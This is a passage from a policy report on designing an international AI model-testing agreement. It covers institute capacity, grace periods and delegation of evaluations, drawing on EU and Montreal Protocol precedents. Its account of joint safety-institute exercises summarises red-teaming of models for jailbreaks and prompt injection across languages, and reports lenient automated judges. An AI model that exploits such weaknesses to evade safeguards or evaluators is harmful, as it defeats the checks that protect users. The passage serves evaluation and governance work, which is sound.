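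Defenders of the scores have some good replies. The index's makers had concluded in 2019 that no country was fully prepared, so ranking first did not mean a country was ready. They also argued that the index measured a country's capacity, which its government can fail to use. The detailed entries were more informative than the total, since the United States ranked 175th out of 195 for access to healthcare. The early comparisons were also seriously flawed, because countries with weak health systems tend to undercount deaths and have young populations, both of which make low-scoring countries look successful. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, used estimates of excess deaths, adjusted for age, and found that higher scores were associated with lower mortality.

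That last result reasonably supports using the index to describe countries on average. It is much less useful to the drafters, who must decide about one country at a time. For example, assigning pandemic duties from the 2019 ranking would have given the most demanding ones to the United States and the United Kingdom.

Governments' willingness to use their testing capacity is just as hard to score in AI. Wählisch points out that the Trump administration renamed the American institute in 2025 and moved its mission towards national security, innovation and competitiveness. An election can therefore change what the same people and computers are used for. An agreement could reduce this problem by having each assessment expire after perhaps a year or two, and by relying more on practical trials than on documents.

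### What the joint exercises measured

NAAIMES members carried out three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025, the closest thing so far to a practical trial. They ran the exercises to improve their methods rather than to rank one another, but they left a record of who did what.

Joint testing began with a pilot in October and November 2024, which is now mainly of historical interest. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public sets of questions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that, on a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore at first measured 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The American and Singaporean scores differed even though both teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The three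 teams then shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to different limits on answer length and differences in how their software picked the final answer out of the text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

On a reading-comprehension test, the UK institute gave the model a score of 73.3, Singapore's gave it 77.5 and the American institute gave it 82.7. None of them had made a mistake, but the American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions. If an agreement had set a threshold of 80 on a test like this, only the American institute would have found the model above it. A member that receives only the scores cannot tell whether they differ because of a mistake or because the institutes tested the model differently.

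Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which members published in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes its main part, which tested whether safeguards still work in languages other than English. The Singaporean team gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. A third model judged the answers, and people who knew the language then checked its judgments. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own set-ups, while Canada, France, Kenya and South Korea translated, annotated and analysed. The UK led a separate part on cyber security.

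The models' safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English. The automated judge was a bigger worry, because Adan and colleagues report that it disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. The highest rates were 18.9% for Japanese and 15.0% for Telugu. Japanese is not short of training data, so an agreement could not solve this problem by checking only the languages that are.

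The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Nine of the ten members took part, all except the United States. According to Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cyber attacks. The Australian government also lists Japan as a leader. Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools to prevent real harm. Averaged across the languages, the larger, closed model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the smaller, open one in about 23%.

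Two other models acted as judges, and they disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were also usually more lenient than the reviewers. An institute that relied on automated scoring could therefore report a model as safer than it is, particularly in languages that its staff do not read.

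With 156 tasks, chance can affect the results considerably. The larger model passed 57.1% of the tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, a gap of nearly ten points. If the two sets were independent samples, the 95% interval for that gap would be about 11 points either way, so it would include zero. The Farsi tasks were translations of the English ones, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but Singapore ran each combination only once.

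The Canadian team's work on Farsi is the best example of why someone has to interpret the scores. When the user's request was harmless, including when an attacker had hidden malicious instructions in the material, both models appeared safer in Farsi than in English. The team read the records and found many more failed attempts to use the tools in Farsi. They concluded that the models were less able to carry out harmful instructions in Farsi and expected safety to get worse as the models' Farsi improved. An official who saw only the pass rate would have concluded that the models were safer in Farsi.

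For the cyber part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 practice hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. The models solved many tasks in the easier set and few in the harder one. A fault in the practice computers can make a model fail and so look less dangerous than it is. On the easier set, a keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One task named a file that did not exist, which directly caused four of the ten attempts to fail.

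The published report also contains a mistake that would suit the interpretation trial in the table above. In the detailed results, more randomness in the models' choices made model E less successful and had little effect on model F, but the list of key findings swaps the two models. An official who read only the key findings would adjust the settings of the wrong model.

The exercises are reasonable evidence about staff, computing power and the ability to interpret results, but almost no evidence about the other three components. The institutes did not test unreleased frontier models or look for severe dangers such as help with a biological weapon. They did not have to protect a secret model's weights, persuade a developer to hand it over or use classified knowledge of real attackers. An institute that did well in all three exercises might still be unable to do what the agreement requires.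 The exercises are also getting old, and Adan and colleagues had found no later published one by October 2026.

### Eight institutes compared

The table combines the institutes' legal powers with Adan and colleagues' count of what each did in the three exercises.

| Institute | Legal power over developers | Exercises it led | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None to compel access | 3 | 3 |
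| United States | None known; the White House's review is voluntary | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | Can demand access to evaluate general-purpose models on the EU market | 0 | 1 |
| Japan | None known | 1 | 1 |
| Singapore | None known | 3 | 3 |
| South Korea | An AI law has been in force since January 2026; its reach over unreleased models is unknown | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | None known | 0 | 0 |
| Germany (planned) | Undecided | – | – |

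The two right-hand columns have gaps. The published account of the pilot names only its three leaders, and a blank may mean that nobody recorded a contribution or that an institute chose a smaller role. Neither Canada, a rich country, nor Kenya has documented model runs in any of the exercises, so national income is a poor substitute for an assessment of testing capacity.

The UK has the strongest record of access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say its institute found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests, and the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026) confirms that the UK tested Anthropic's Mythos model. But this access depends on the companies' permission, and only new legislation would change that.

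The EU's position is nearly the reverse. Under the AI Act, the Commission can request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it and can fine a provider that refuses. But the Act does not require the Commission's approval before a release, and the AI Office's only documented model runs in the joint exercises were in the cyber part of the third exercise. A ranking by total score would not show that the two would work well together.

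Budgets and staff are much harder to compare. We have no current official totals for either at any of the eight institutes, so an agreement would have to make members file them in a common format. British funding announcements show why a common format is needed. In October 2026, the government announced a package worth more than £600 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents it as a plan for economic opportunity and the growth of British AI firms as well as for safety. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that only £120 million was extra money for the AI Security Institute, with another £100 million for a separate biosecurity laboratory. A further £130 million was for AI cyber defence, according to Stan's *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (2026). Using the headline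 figure would therefore overstate the institute's increase about fivefold. The £500 million that the government announced in November also covers cyber defence, so it is not a testing budget either.

The joint exercises give a rough idea of how many people each institute could spare, but not of how large the institute is. Adan and colleagues estimated from the order of names that the report on agents had 12 authors from Singapore, 11 from the UK, seven from South Korea, four each from the EU's AI Office and Kenya, and three from Japan. Australia had 14, more than Singapore or the UK, which led the exercise.

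Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing power of its own. In the third exercise it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Only one other member outside the leadership wrote new tasks. Singapore then ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. On the six components, Kenya would get credit for staff and for interpreting results in Kiswahili, and a "lacks" or "unknown" for most of the rest. These strengths suit Kenya to the duty of supplying tasks on local conditions, but combining the components into a single low total would hide them.

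Germany's institute shows how early the assessment needs to start. The National Security Council decided to create it in June 2026, and by September four cities were competing to host it. Wählisch also describes a dispute over its purpose. The industry association Bitkom wants it to concentrate on threats from frontier models to national security and technological sovereignty, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover issues such as privacy and the use of AI at work. The government still has to decide which authority could demand corrective action from a developer if the institute found a serious danger. Until it does, an assessor would have to leave all six entries for the new institute blank, although Germany could already take part in evaluations through the EU's AI Office.

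## Choosing between common rules, grace periods, opt-outs and two-speed membership

Applying the same rules to every member from the same day would suit neither Kenya nor Germany. Kenya's institute has no documented means of running a frontier model, while Germany's new institute may have them within a few years. The European Union has had members this uneven for decades and has often let its rules vary between them. Political scientists call this differentiated integration, meaning that members cooperate without all being bound by the same rules at the same time.

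Drafters who do not want common rules for every duty have three main alternatives. A grace period delays a rule for a member until a date the agreement sets. An opt-out exempts one member from a rule permanently. In a two-speed arrangement, one group takes on the full duties first and expects the rest to follow. These are hard to tell apart when an agreement starts, because a government with a three-year delay and a government with an opt-out both do nothing. The most useful evidence is therefore what later happened to older exemptions.

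### Time, groups and subjects

*A Categorization of Differentiated Integration* (Stubb, 1996) contains the field's best-known classification of these arrangements. Its author, Alexander Stubb, is now President of Finland and co-launched September's Call for Control. According to the summary in *Ever looser union* (Schimmelfennig, Leuffen and Rittberger, 2011), rules can differ by time ("multi-speed"), by space ("variable geometry") or by matter ("à la carte").

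In the example agreement, differentiation by time would give the 14 non-testing members a later date for some or all of their duties. Differentiation by space would put the six testing members in a lasting group with its own rules. Differentiation by matter would let each government choose which subjects its commitments cover, so one might accept tests for biological weapons and refuse them for cyber attacks.

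Letting governments opt out by subject looks like the worst fit for testing. With four categories of threat, each government could pick from 16 combinations, and a developer releasing one model might face many of them. A lasting group of testers is easier to defend, since a few good evaluators can serve everyone, but its members would have no particular reason to let others in.

InDivEU's *What is differentiated integration* (2022), a manual from a European research project, separates temporary differences from permanent ones. That distinction matters more to the agreement's drafters than whether the rules vary by group of members or by subject, because a two-speed agreement becomes a two-tier one if the slower group never adopts the common rules.

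### What draws outsiders in

Whether the slower group eventually joins depends partly on what it misses by staying out. *Bringing Together Or Driving Apart the Union* (Kölliker, 2001) explains this with the theory of public goods. Reluctant states tend to join in the end if participants can keep the benefits from outsiders and each new participant increases those benefits. They are least likely to join if nobody can exclude them and the participants are protecting a common resource that each state can use up. Four other kinds of goods fall between these extremes.

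Kölliker compared the theory with four European policies. The single currency, the Schengen area without internal border checks and the Dublin Convention on asylum claims all had strong features of the first kind, and all three succeeded. The fourth, tax harmonisation, had proved extremely difficult. A country that keeps its taxes low can attract companies from countries that raise theirs, so each new participant makes staying out more profitable.

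Four cases is a small sample, and later events fit the theory less well. Denmark and Sweden could easily meet the conditions for the euro, but their voters do not want it. Benefits do attract countries, but national feeling can outweigh them.

Sensitive test results are the part of an AI agreement that most resembles Schengen. Members can withhold them from outsiders, and a new member places little burden on the others while adding incident reports or tests in another language. The theory predicts that governments will join to get these results, but will be much less interested in findings that anyone can read, such as those the Paris Declaration's signatories plan to put in a public repository. Members could therefore try to attract governments by publishing almost nothing, but that would be a mistake if hospitals elsewhere missed a warning they needed. A reasonable compromise would be to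 send urgent warnings to every government and reserve full reports and technical briefings for members.

Members can also restrict access to unreleased models, but here each additional team of evaluators takes up the developer's time and creates another place from which the weights could leak. Outsiders would want to join, and the states and companies already inside would have reasons to keep them out. Good will is unlikely to resolve this conflict, so the agreement should give any member that meets the standard for testing a right to access.

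General safety gives states almost no incentive to join. If a host state blocks a dangerous closed model, people in countries that never signed are about as safe as people in those that did. The duty to refuse shelter to developers avoiding tests makes joining even less attractive. As with tax harmonisation, each state that turns such a developer away increases what the remaining states could gain by accepting it. A two-speed agreement that offered only safety would probably always have a slower group.

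### Which exemptions ended in the European Union

The best evidence on how long exemptions last comes from the political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Thomas Winzen. Their dataset records which articles of the main EU treaties bind each country in each year. Exemptions that start and end together in the same policy area count as one, so staying out of Schengen counts once even though it involves more than 150 articles.

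Schimmelfennig and Winzen's first study of these data, *Instrumental and Constitutional Differentiation in the European Union* (2014), distinguished two sources of exemptions. "Instrumental" exemptions come from enlargement and reflect worries about efficiency and the distribution of costs. "Constitutional" exemptions come from treaty revisions, when some governments feel that integration has gone far enough.

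In *Explaining differentiation in European Union treaties*, Winzen and Schimmelfennig then examined which countries get each kind. They counted every combination of treaty, policy area and country from the Maastricht Treaty to Croatia's accession as one opportunity for an exemption, and used logistic regression to estimate what made a country more likely to take it. In treaty revisions, exemptions occurred only in core state powers, such as currency, policing and border control, and went to countries where many citizens identified only with their own nation. In enlargement, exemptions went more often to poorer countries, although the evidence for this was less consistent.

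According to Schimmelfennig and Tekin (2023), in *Die differenzierte Integration und die Zukunft der Europäischen Union*, almost 90% of the exemptions arising from enlargement had expired by early 2023, while more than 40% of those ever agreed through treaty revisions in core state powers were still active. The total number of exemptions in force had fallen to 61, the lowest since the eastern enlargement of 2004.

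Those figures somewhat overstate the EU's success. Accession treaties usually set an end date for exemptions, so a high rate of expiry shows that governments respected the dates, but it does not show that the new members had become more capable. The EU had also admitted no new members since 2013, so no new exemptions were lowering the rate. The United Kingdom held a seventh of all active exemptions when it left in 2020, and exemptions that ended because a member left are hardly successes.

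A typical exemption for weak capacity let the countries that joined the EU in 2004 keep some state aid for industries that were not ready for competition, and it expired on schedule or nearly so. Denmark is the standard example of exemptions based on sovereignty. After the Maastricht Treaty, it obtained exemptions from the single currency, defence, and justice and home affairs. Danish voters refused to give up the justice exemption in 2015. They gave up the defence exemption in June 2022, after almost 30 years, following Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The currency exemption remains.

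Much of the apparent leniency towards weak members was exclusion. *Eastern enlargement and differentiated integration*, which uses the same data, counts six differences from the common rules for nearly every eastern country that joined in 2004. It classifies only two as relieving the newcomers of a burden. The other four kept them out of something they wanted: the euro, Schengen, and the free movement of their workers and services. By 2013, most of the six had ended, and those that remained concerned the euro and limits on foreigners' purchases of land.

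Two of these exclusions show that graduation, a member's move from lighter duties to full ones, can fail whether the weaker state or the stronger states control the timing. New EU members are legally required to adopt the euro once they meet certain economic conditions, but there is no deadline, and a government that does not want the euro can avoid meeting them. The University of Athens' *The EU Member-States and Differentiated Integration* lists six members still outside the euro in 2026, and only Denmark has a formal opt-out. Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU in 2007 but were still waiting to enter Schengen in early 2023, because existing members had to agree and some would not. Telle, in *Differentiated membership, strategic necessity, and the risk to ever-closer union*, thinks they would probably have gone on waiting without the urgency that Russia's invasion of Ukraine created.

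A country's formal status also doesn't reliably show how it will behave. Schilin and Schramm (2025), in *Insider, outsider, or both*, found that eight countries outside the euro joined the Fiscal Compact, a treaty on budget discipline written mainly for the 17 countries then using the currency. Eight Schengen members brought back border checks when record numbers of asylum seekers arrived, and most kept them well past the six months that the rules allowed. They never asked for an exemption, so a count of legal opt-outs would not include them.

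### Why host states are the harder problem

In the EU, lasting exemptions go to states with bargaining power, while weak states get delays and temporary exclusions, which is a bad sign for an AI agreement. A government that dislikes a treaty revision can veto it, so the others offer it an opt-out in exchange for its consent. A poor country applying to join has no veto and badly needs access to the EU market, so the existing members set its terms.

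In the example agreement, the 14 non-testing members are in roughly the position of the poor candidates. The two host states are closer to Denmark or Britain, since an agreement without them would cover few frontier models, and both could present foreign testing as a threat to national security. But nobody else can perform their main duty, which is to make developers submit models. An opt-out for a host state is therefore the most damaging exemption, as well as the one most likely to last. If each host state releases half of the six models a year and one of them opts out, three models a year escape testing, however generous the grace periods for the other 18 members.

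### Domination and lasting division

Some scholars object to differentiation even when it works as planned. Eriksen (2018), in *Political differentiation and the problem of dominance*, argues that differentiation between closely connected economies can undermine democratic self-rule. A state that stays out of an arrangement is still affected by what the others decide. The University of Oslo, where Eriksen works, gives the example of Norway, which accepts EU regulations in return for market access but has little say in making them.

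This objection applies with some force to a two-speed AI agreement. If the six testing members started alone, they would write the testing standards, choose the threats and set the thresholds before the other 14 arrived. A government that joined later might find that the tests ignored its languages and hospitals, and that changing them required the consent of states that saw no problem. Giving all 20 members a vote from the start would help, but by itself it would let the 14 impose all the work on the six. One solution is a double majority, in which a rule on testing needs 14 of the 20 votes, including at least four from the six testing members. The six would then need the support of at least eight other members to pass a testing rule, and the 14 could not pass one alone.

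The other common objection is that temporary differences become permanent. *Grand Theories, Differentiated Integration* (Schimmelfennig and Winzen, 2019) found that existing exemptions make further ones more likely. *Cascading opt-outs*, their later study of the euro and migration crises, concluded that a crisis alone is unlikely to multiply exemptions, but that new treaties written in response tend to repeat and extend the existing pattern of exemptions. An AI agreement will need frequent amendment, so there would be many occasions for this to happen.

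There is evidence on the other side too. *Differentiated EU integration* (Schimmelfennig and Winzen, 2020) describes most EU differentiation as multi-speed and its core as open to newcomers. In *Differentiated integration as symbolic politics*, Genschel, Jachtenfuchs and Migliorati (2022) found that countries with opt-outs often have strong practical reasons to rejoin the policies they left, and that participating countries have good reasons to help them do so. Kröger and Loughran surveyed experts for *The benefits and risks for the EU of ‘differentiated integration’* and found mixed support for differentiation, with some notable disagreements.

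Ukraine's candidacy has made the argument practical again. Schimmelfennig, in *'Differentiated membership' would overcome the EU's enlargement dilemma*, proposes that candidates join early but receive full rights and benefits only as their institutions improve, which would keep up the incentive to reform after accession. Telle replies that domestic politics in the older members can stall the final step, as it did over Schengen, and that some existing members may be tempted to reduce their own obligations. *EU Enlargement*, from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, describes some versions of staged accession as second-class membership. *Challenge accepted* (2026), from the Dutch institute Clingendael, reviews a proposal by France, Germany and the Benelux countries for a new generation of accession treaties and warns that the proposal's emphasis on managing risk may make membership less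 attractive.

For testing, it seems better to start with early membership and later benefits, because a state outside the agreement has no duty to refuse shelter. Telle's objection is mainly a reason not to let the older members control the last step.

### How far the European lessons carry over

The EU can make its exemptions end partly because it has a court that can fine members, a common budget that supports poorer regions, and a market that most neighbours need access to. An AI agreement would start with none of these, although its drafters could create weaker versions. The EU's expiry rate of almost 90% is therefore best treated as an upper limit for an AI agreement. The finding about who asks for which exemption should apply better, because governments bring their bargaining power and national sensitivities to any negotiation.

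EU officials also had time, because a rule on state aid means much the same after seven years, whereas a test written for today's frontier models may be useless after two.

### The ten-year delay in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, made a grace period work without a court like the EU's. Under *Article 5*, as published by the UN Environment Programme, a developing country could delay its compliance with the control measures by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled substances per person a year. It could meet that condition on the day the treaty took effect for it or at any later time until 1 January 1999.

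Under the original wording published by UNEP, a country that used the delay could not consume more than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. For a country of 50 million people, that meant up to 15,000 tonnes. Its later cuts would start from its average consumption in 1995 to 1997 or from 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. A baseline based on future consumption gives a government some reason to consume more before it is measured, and the limit reduced that incentive.

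For chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known group of these chemicals, the blogger dramarnathgiri (2013) reproduces the two timetables.

| Step | Developed countries | Developing countries under Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | Average of 1995–97 |
| Freeze | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| First large cut | 75% by January 1994 | 50% by January 2005 |
| Next cut | – | 85% by January 2007 |
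| Phase-out | January 1996 | January 2010 |

Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries had to freeze CFC use ten years after richer countries did, but they had 14 more years to end it. Article 5 tied their delay to the timetable agreed in London in 1990, which ended CFC use in 2000. Richer countries later moved their own deadline forward to 1996, while the deadline for developing countries stayed at 2010. The parties confirmed the ten-year delay at a planned review in 1995, according to the adjustments published by the University of Oregon, rather than reopening the question every year.

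The delay also covered only part of the treaty. The treaty text, reprinted in the NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019), puts data reporting and controls on trade with non-parties in separate articles from the control measures that Article 5 let countries postpone. A developing country therefore had to file reports as a full party well before it had to cut anything. A committee of only ten members played a central part in classifying and reclassifying countries, so a government could not simply declare itself eligible.

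The encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* gives projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica. The grace period did not prevent this success, contrary to what an opponent of delays would have expected. It does not explain all of the success, however, since the treaty also funded conversion and restricted trade with non-members.

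The comparison with ozone is limited because one untested AI model, or one country that shelters its developer, can do a great deal of harm immediately. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of gas that all countries release, so a small user that continued for ten years did little harm. The length of the delay also matters. At six frontier models a year, a ten-year delay would cover 60 releases, compared with 18 for a three-year delay.

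The eligibility rule transfers better to AI. Article 5 used a measured quantity, so a government could not qualify just by calling itself developing. The AI counterpart is the training threshold. A member would keep its lighter duties only while no company trains a model above that threshold in its territory.

### Which duties can wait

Drafters can take each of the five duties in turn and work through four questions, stopping at the first "yes":

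1. Would one member's failure put all the others at risk? If so, the duty binds from the start every member to which it applies, and a member that struggles gets help.
2. Could another member do the work and share the result? If so, the agreement can waive the duty.
3. Is the obstacle a shortage of staff, money or law that the member could make good within a few years? If so, it gets a grace period with an end date.
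4. Is the government able but unwilling? If so, any exemption will probably last, and the others should grant it only if the agreement would still work without that member's contribution forever.

If the answer to all four questions is no, the common rule applies. The order of the questions matters. For example, a government that asks for extra time before it must refuse shelter may have a real shortage of inspectors, but the answer to the first question has already decided its request.

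| Duty | Rule for the example agreement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers submit models | Binds both host states from the start; the other 18 members get two years to pass a law | One host state without a law leaves all its developers untested |
| Run the tests | Waived for the 14 non-testing members | A few good evaluators can serve everyone |
| Judge the results | Three-year grace period for the 14 | Each member decides for itself, but officials need training |
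| Restrict use at home | Emergency power from the start; full powers after three years | The harm mostly stays at home, except in an emergency |
| Refuse shelter | Binds all 20 from the start | A developer needs only one willing state |

A delay for submission laws is safe only if no frontier model appears in the meantime, so a member without the law must forbid any training run above the threshold until the law is in force. A government that wants a large data centre therefore has good reason to pass it quickly. The emergency power only involves ordering cloud companies to withhold one named model for perhaps 90 days, so a parliament could pass it in a short bill. A full system for hospitals, banks and power companies takes longer.

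The 14 members excused from running tests would still supply test tasks in their own languages and about local conditions, and would report incidents. As in the Montreal Protocol, a state can be a full member and be exempt from only one duty.

The agreement can require every member to refuse shelter to developers from the day it joins, if it makes states pass the necessary law before joining. This gives a small ministry time to prepare before its state is bound. Some states will join later than they would have liked, though, and until they do, a developer could take shelter there.

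### Dates and graduation tests for 20 members

Suppose the example agreement takes effect on 1 January 2028.

| Date | What begins | How a member shows it is ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | All 20 members refuse shelter and hold the emergency power; both host states compel submission; the six testing members test | It presents the laws before it joins |
| 1 January 2030 | The other 18 members have submission laws | Lawyers from two other members check that the law covers unreleased models and penalises refusal |
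| 1 January 2031 | The 14 non-testing members judge results and hold full powers to restrict models | Officials pass a trial on evaluation reports and carry out a practice restriction |
| 1 January 2032 | Any extension ends | No further extension is possible |

All 14 non-testing members get the same dates. Some could be ready sooner, and those that are can graduate early. EU negotiators treated countries in the same enlargement round much alike, and *Eastern enlargement and differentiated integration* suggests that this speeds up talks because no candidate expects to gain from a private deal.

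The trial on reports could work as follows. Officials receive ten evaluation reports, some of them with a serious planted fault, and say which ones they would rely on. Someone who guesses gets each report right half the time, and the chance of at least eight correct answers is

(45 + 10 + 1) / 2^10 ≈ 5.5%

With a pass mark of eight, an official team that judges each report correctly 90% of the time would pass about 93% of the time. A pass mark of nine would cut a guesser's chance of passing to about 1%, but the competent team would then fail about one time in four. Eight is therefore a sensible mark if retakes are rare. With three attempts, a guesser's chance of passing rises to about 16%, so each retake should use new reports and come at least six months later.

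In the practice restriction, the agreement's secretariat would name a harmless test service without warning, and the member would have 72 hours to make its cloud companies withhold it. This could reveal practical gaps in a statute that has never been used, such as the lack of a telephone number for the right official.

The euro and Schengen show why a member's duty should depend on the date and its benefits on the test. In this design, the duty begins on its date whether or not the member has passed, so a government gains nothing by failing on purpose. The benefits, such as full reports and technical briefings, begin as soon as the member passes, and the other members cannot vote to block them. A panel drawn equally from testing and non-testing members would mark the test without knowing whose answers they were. A member that has not passed by 2031 would apply the restrictions that the testing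 members recommend, unless its government published reasons for departing from them. Eriksen would probably still call that domination, though the right to depart is meant to soften it.

Some of the 14 may want to go further and run tests themselves. They would have to pass the containment drill and repeat an evaluation another member had already finished, without seeing the result. Host states will worry that each member that qualifies adds another team with access to secret models. Rotation would limit each model to three outside teams, however many members qualified. Six models would then need 18 evaluations a year, or three for each of six testing members and about two each if their number grows to ten.

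A member could ask for one 12-month extension if it named what was missing, and 14 of the 20 members would have to agree. If they took no action, the grace period would end. International bodies often fail to act, so if exemptions continued until somebody objected, most of them would continue.

### Signs that a delay is becoming permanent

The timetable creates 46 grace periods: 18 for submission laws, 14 for judging results and 14 for full powers at home. If they expired at the EU's rate, four or five would still be running long after they were due to end, and the number would probably be higher without a court. A few late members would be normal. If more than a quarter of the 14 members ask for an extension in the same year, the more likely explanation is that the date was unrealistic or the promised help never came.

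Repeated extensions are the clearest warning sign, so the design allows only one. Some governments may keep lighter duties deliberately, which calls for different remedies. The reasons they give for requesting an extension can also be informative. A government that cites two unfilled posts and a delayed bill has a capacity problem. If a well-staffed ministry mainly cites national independence, its request is closer to a Danish opt-out, and the other members should decide on it as if it will be permanent.

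When the agreement is amended, states with unfinished grace periods may ask for new ones. For example, they might do so if the members extended testing in 2030 to models that companies use only internally. Old patterns of exemption spread to new rules this way in the EU, and each request would look reasonable by itself. The agreement could require a member to finish its existing grace periods before it receives another.

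Members with full duties also need monitoring. A host state might suspend submission for one urgent release, then for another, without requesting an exemption, much as Schengen members prolonged their border checks. It might also repeatedly cite security reasons to turn away evaluators from a country that had passed every test. Neither would appear in a list of legal exemptions, so the secretariat should publish each year how many frontier models went on sale without a test and how many qualified evaluators asked for access and did not get it.

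## Deciding who tests for members that cannot

The example agreement excuses 14 of its 20 members from running tests, but from 2031 their officials still have to judge test results. Those results could come from a lead state (a member that evaluates models on behalf of others), several recognised authorities, a joint international body, or accredited private firms.

Members that use someone else's tests can give up more or less control. Under delegation, a member hands the evaluation to another state or a joint body. Under reliance, it uses another authority's assessment but keeps the right to decide. A member can combine the two by delegating only the testing, so that it can still refuse a model its delegate has passed.

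### Why a delegate's interests matter

Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The principal, here a non-testing member, depends on an agent that knows more about the work and has interests of its own. The gap in knowledge would do little harm if their interests matched. Airline passengers cannot judge a pilot's flying, but the pilot also wants to land safely. A host state's institute may have less reason to share the aims of the members that rely on it.

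Suppose that institute finds a danger in a model that a company in its own country is about to release. Stopping the release would cost the host 10 units in lost business. Allowing it would cause expected harm of 6 units at home and 30 units in the other 19 members. The host does better by staying silent, although the 20 members together would suffer harm of 36 to avoid a cost of 10. If *c* is the host's cost of stopping a release, *h* the harm at home and *H* the harm to the other members, a self-interested host and the membership as a whole disagree whenever

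*h* < *c* < *h* + *H*

Dangers that mainly affect foreign languages or foreign infrastructure fit this description best. The institute could find less by testing less thoroughly, so it would not have to lie.

An intelligence service may also want to keep a finding secret so that it can use it. The US National Security Agency reportedly exploited a flaw in Windows for years before it warned Microsoft in early 2017. By then, somebody had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. That May, the WannaCry attack used the tool against computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, even though Britain is one of the agency's closest partners. If a frontier model found many such flaws, its host's government would be tempted to keep them secret far more often.

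The bias can also make an evaluator too harsh. An American institute that tests a Chinese model, or a Chinese institute that tests an American one, has commercial and political reasons to find it dangerous.

### A lead state: aircraft oversight

Under the Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of international civil aviation, the state that registers an aircraft oversees its safety. This works badly when a leasing company registers a plane in Ireland or Bermuda and an airline flies it from a base thousands of kilometres away. Article 83 *bis*, in force since 1997, lets the registering state transfer some or all of its duties to the state where the airline has its main place of business. The transferable duties cover the rules of the air, radio licences, airworthiness certificates and crew licences.

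The state of registry and the airline's state agree in writing which duties to transfer. Other countries must recognise the transfer once the two states have registered it with the International Civil Aviation Organization or notified those countries directly. The airline's state then takes over responsibility and liability for those duties from the state of registry. It also pays for the inspections and can recover the cost through fees.

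Most of these transfers attract no attention, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 severely tested one. Russian airlines were then flying several hundred leased planes on Bermuda's register. Russia had taken over part of their oversight under an Article 83 *bis* agreement, while Bermuda had kept responsibility for airworthiness. Sanctions made Bermuda's oversight impossible, so it suspended the planes' airworthiness certificates in March. It had the authority to do this but could not ground planes in Russia, which put many of them on its own register and kept flying them.

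A member that does not test models but keeps its power to restrict them would be in a better position than Bermuda, because it could still act within its own territory. The aviation rule also transfers duties to the state nearest the operator, whose inspectors can check the aircraft in person. For frontier models, the equivalent is the host state, which has the best access but also the strongest reason to protect the company. A lead state without a frontier developer would have less of a conflict of interest, but it would need the host's permission to see the model.

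### Several recognised authorities: medicines

Medicines regulators also vary in capacity, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has estimated that only about three in ten can carry out all their functions. WHO therefore assesses the stronger regulators and publishes a list of those that others can reasonably rely on. It listed the first three, from Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland, in October 2023. The American regulator and the EU's network joined in 2024, and the list had 39 authorities by August 2025. WHO can list an authority for only some functions, and the same approach would suit the AI institutes because their capacities are uneven.

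A manufacturer that wants to sell a medicine in a smaller country after a listed authority has approved it typically submits the same file there and consents to the release of the assessment report. The manufacturer pays fees in both countries. The local regulator confirms that the product is identical, considers local matters such as storage in a hot climate, and makes its own decision, for which it remains responsible under WHO's guidance.

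The list is too new to have much of a record, but countries relied on foreign regulators before it existed, and one disputed drug shows why it helps to consult more than one. In June 2021, the American regulator approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease, largely because it reduced a protein in the brain. That December, the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended refusing it because the link between that reduction and any benefit to patients was unproven. The manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024. A country that relied on only one of these authorities would have adopted its judgement, but by reading both reports it could have learned what the experts disagreed about.

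Unlike a drug maker, an AI developer can change its model or filters every week, so a ministry that relies on the institutes' tests would need evidence that they tested the version on sale. AI also has no equivalent of WHO to keep the list, because NAAIMES has no authority to grade its members.

### A joint body: the EU's AI Office

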